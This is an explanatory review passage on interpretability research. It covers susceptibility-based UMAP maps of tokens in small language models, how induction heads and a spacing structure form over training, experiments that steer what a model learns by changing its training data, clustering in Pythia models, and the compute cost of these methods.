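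The same token can have very different susceptibilities in different contexts. In scientific papers, for example, the token "to" has a positive susceptibility for one first-layer head when it is an ordinary word and a negative one when it appears inside a typesetting command for an arrow.

The random-walk objection to essential dynamics doesn't apply to these components, because all the points in a susceptibility map come from one checkpoint and have no meaningful order.

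### What UMAP keeps and loses

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) plots these vectors with UMAP, a nonlinear method that biologists often use to map cells by their gene activity. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer neighbours. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions by pulling linked points together and pushing other points apart.

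The method therefore keeps neighbours together but can badly distort everything else. If three tight clusters lie on a line, centred at 0, 1 and 100, and every point's nearest neighbours are in its own cluster, the graph has no links between clusters and doesn't record that two are close and the third is far away. UMAP also adjusts for local density, so a crowded region and a sparse one can look equally dense. Its axes have no loadings, so a direction in the picture doesn't correspond to a fixed combination of heads.

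UMAP's output depends heavily on the number of neighbours. With too few, it can break a continuous cloud into separate islands. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these faults and say they rely only on large features that also exist in the original 16 dimensions.

### The map at four points in training

Their main map has 260,000 points, 20,000 from each of 13 datasets. They drew it at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 of the small language model's training, and coloured the tokens by type. The final map shows a long, thin body with coloured bands, which they call the "rainbow serpent".

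It is long because PC1 dominates. With both layers together, PC1 explains 98.8 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end. Each head's susceptibilities are first scaled to the same variance, so these figures mean that the correlation between a typical pair of heads falls from about 0.99 to about 0.95. The heads become slightly more specialised, but their susceptibilities remain highly correlated.

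Wang and colleagues describe the layout in anatomical terms, and in one place they put word starts at the wrong end. According to their component loadings, word starts are at the tail, where most attention heads express the tokens, and word endings are towards the head.

| Change | When | Other evidence from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Little sorting by token type | Up to step 900 | The model has mostly learned bigrams |
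| Spacing tokens start moving towards the tail | From about 1,000 | None known |
| Susceptibilities to induction patterns start rising | Slowly from about 2,000, then rapidly before 10,000 | Previous-token and induction heads start to connect at about 2,000 |
| Induction patterns separate from word endings | Between 9,000 and 17,500 | Induction heads form between 8,500 and 17,000 |

The last change makes the body visibly thicker. Among induction-pattern tokens, the share of variance along PC2 grows from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between the second and third maps. This increase is measured in the original vectors, so UMAP can't have produced it.

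The changes match the formation of induction heads well, but the four pictures are weak evidence about timing. Wang and colleagues chose the steps to match the stages found with the LLC, so any change during a stage will appear between two pictures. Their plots of the average susceptibility for each type of token over training show the timing better. Those curves support a slow start near step 2,000 and a fast rise around the beginning of the induction stage.

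### The spacing fin

The researchers also found a structure they hadn't been looking for, a fin of spaces, newlines and similar tokens that gradually forms and sticks out of the body. The tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens. Those closer to its outer edge follow more spaces on average, and some at the edge follow hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, but they have no mechanism for it comparable to the one for induction.

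The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens change with the number of spaces before them, which supports the fin independently of UMAP. The fin also appears in all four training runs. It isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense clump. Wang and colleagues conclude that the information separating these tokens must lie in PC4 or beyond, and give this as a reason to prefer UMAP.

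How the fin develops is less certain. In the main run, it breaks off from the body by step 9,000 and later reattaches at both ends. One other run shows a similar break, but the remaining two do not. UMAP can exaggerate separation and reattachment, since a few links between neighbours may determine whether two groups touch. However, the break in the main run still appeared when the number of neighbours was increased from 45 to 125.

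Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and interpreted only the features that appeared in every version. They also changed the minimum spacing between points and saw little difference. These are sensible checks for artifacts of the settings, but they can't establish whether the fin reflects counting. The model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) probably makes the fin more prominent, because it produces many separate space tokens.

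### Maps from behaviour alone

A map of tokens can be made without susceptibilities by treating the columns of the essential dynamics data matrix, instead of its rows, as points. Each token's coordinates are then its history over training. The loadings already provide a linear version of this map.

Losses are probably the easiest quantity to map. Suppose a researcher saves three checkpoints and finds losses of 5, 1 and 1 on a token that bigrams can predict, but 5, 5 and 1 on a token that requires an induction head. These loss histories are far apart, so a map would place the two tokens in different positions. Applying UMAP to thousands of such histories would group tokens by when the model learned to predict them.

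A closing bracket and a repeated surname could have the same loss history if the model learned to predict both at the same time. A loss map would place them together, but a susceptibility map should separate them if different heads are responsible for the predictions. The loss map also combines all of training into one map. Each token has only one loss at a given checkpoint, so a separate map for each checkpoint needs more data per token, such as the complete list of logits. A map of logits would group contexts by what the model predicts, but it would not show which heads are responsible.

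Baker and colleagues tested whether susceptibilities merely repeat simpler measurements. One head's susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the loss on each token. For two heads on two datasets, susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss from removing the head. In a passage of legal text, one head's susceptibilities visibly marked repeated phrases, while neither of the other measurements did.

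These tests rule out a simple linear relationship at the end of training, but a token's whole loss history might still contain much of the same structure. A UMAP of loss histories for the same 260,000 tokens would test this with little compute. If the coloured bands and the spacing fin appeared there too, the main reason to compute susceptibilities, which takes more compute, would be that they can identify heads.

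A 2023 method by Michaud and colleagues lies between the two approaches. It groups tokens by the gradient of their loss, which shows how each weight would have to change to improve the prediction. Most of its clusters contain a single predicted token, whereas susceptibility clusters more often combine different tokens.

### Changing the data to test a component

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested PC2 by intervening in training. They found tokens with strongly negative PC2 scores, most of them induction patterns, and changed how much those tokens counted in the loss. They trained four models at each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4.

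With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed, and PC2's explained variance did not grow as it had in the original model. Higher weights made the heads form sooner and more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. These results are much stronger evidence than a match in timing, because they show that the tokens PC2 selects help cause the change the map displays.

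Susceptibilities may not have been necessary to find those tokens. Anyone who knows about induction heads could search the text for repeated pairs and remove them from the loss, and would expect a similar result. A useful comparison would be to reweight an equal number of tokens chosen by that rule.

Their other experiment, a better test of the prediction, used transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only counts brackets, and different models learn different rules. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design extra training examples that should make one rule more complex, as measured by the LLC, and so less likely to emerge.

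| Training data | Mean accuracy on strings that distinguish the rules |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Examples chosen to disfavour nesting | 0.004 |
| Examples chosen to disfavour counting | 0.497 |

Each row averages 100 models, and a high score means more of them learned to check nesting. Both interventions worked in the intended direction. However, the examples meant to raise the LLC of counting instead lowered the LLC of both rules, and more so for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest the changes to the data were too large for a formula that describes only tiny shifts.

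### Clusters in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) give UMAP a smaller role in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calling it "purely illustrative". They computed 780,000 susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. They then subtracted each token's average across heads, which removes the variation that all heads share and probably much of the shared term in the estimator. To find clusters, they linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to vectors outside the group.

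This procedure found 510 clusters. Many group tokens by function as well as identity. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while variable names that follow a multiplication sign fall in the same cluster. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, more than 90 per cent of the examples shared a single theme.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with a simple model. Each continuation follows its context for a mixture of reasons, and its susceptibility vector is the corresponding mixture of the network's responses to those reasons. Two tokens with similar mixtures should therefore lie close together. If the network doesn't yet respond to a pattern, that pattern can't separate tokens, which would explain why the early maps of the smaller model show so little sorting.

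About half of the clusters, 259, matched features from sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact share. The clusters also remained more tightly linked than random groups in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. This is a weak test, because tokens that merely share the same predicted word would probably pass it. Clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models presumably recognise more patterns. Noisier sampling may partly explain the low counts.

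Problems with sampling at scale also appear in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which reports that standard settings move each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. When they tightened the sampler enough to preserve the predictions, the samples no longer reflected the loss at all. They studied the LLC, but susceptibilities use the same kind of sampler. With the pull towards the checkpoint that Baker and colleagues use, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain spreads to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.06, and many weights in language models are smaller than that. The interpretable clusters and the retraining results show that the measurements contain useful information, but that information may not be about the immediate neighbourhood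 of the checkpoint.

Gordon and colleagues map only fully trained models, so nobody has yet shown that these maps track development in a larger language model. Other 2026 work extends susceptibilities without drawing developmental maps. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses them to reweight the training examples of reward models, which score other models' answers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) follows a susceptibility through the training of a network that simulates colliding particles, and finds that it changed sign when the network began to handle collisions. Most of that team works outside Timaeus, so the result is a modest step towards independent confirmation.

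### Cost compared with projecting outputs

Susceptibilities cost more than output projections because they require a new round of sampling for every head. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as

$$m\,C\,(T + kF) ,$$

where $m$ is the number of heads, $C$ is roughly 100 samples, $T$ is the cost of a training step, $k$ is the number of datasets and $F$ is the cost of running the model forwards.

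| Analysis of the small language model | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 |
| Output projection, every tenth checkpoint | 2 |
| Output projection, all 5,000 checkpoints | 20 |
| Dataset susceptibilities, 29 checkpoints | 200 |
| Token susceptibilities, one checkpoint | 200 |

The figures for output projection are estimates, and the two methods may have been run on different GPUs. The run for token susceptibilities covered about two million tokens, far more than a map needs. Even so, a single map can take ten times as much compute as projecting the outputs of every checkpoint. Baker and colleagues say that analysing a whole training run usually takes about as much compute as training, but for this model it took more than 30 times as much. Their estimate may be more accurate for large models, because training accounts for more of the total compute.

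They paid about $2,000 to map one checkpoint of the Pythia model with 410 million weights, and about $5,000 for one checkpoint of the model with 1.4 billion. Mapping all 154 public checkpoints of the larger model would therefore cost about $770,000, and mapping only 20 would cost about $100,000. They think that sampling fewer heads could reduce the cost considerably. Another way to save money would be to project the outputs of every checkpoint first, then make susceptibility maps only for checkpoints on either side of the largest changes.
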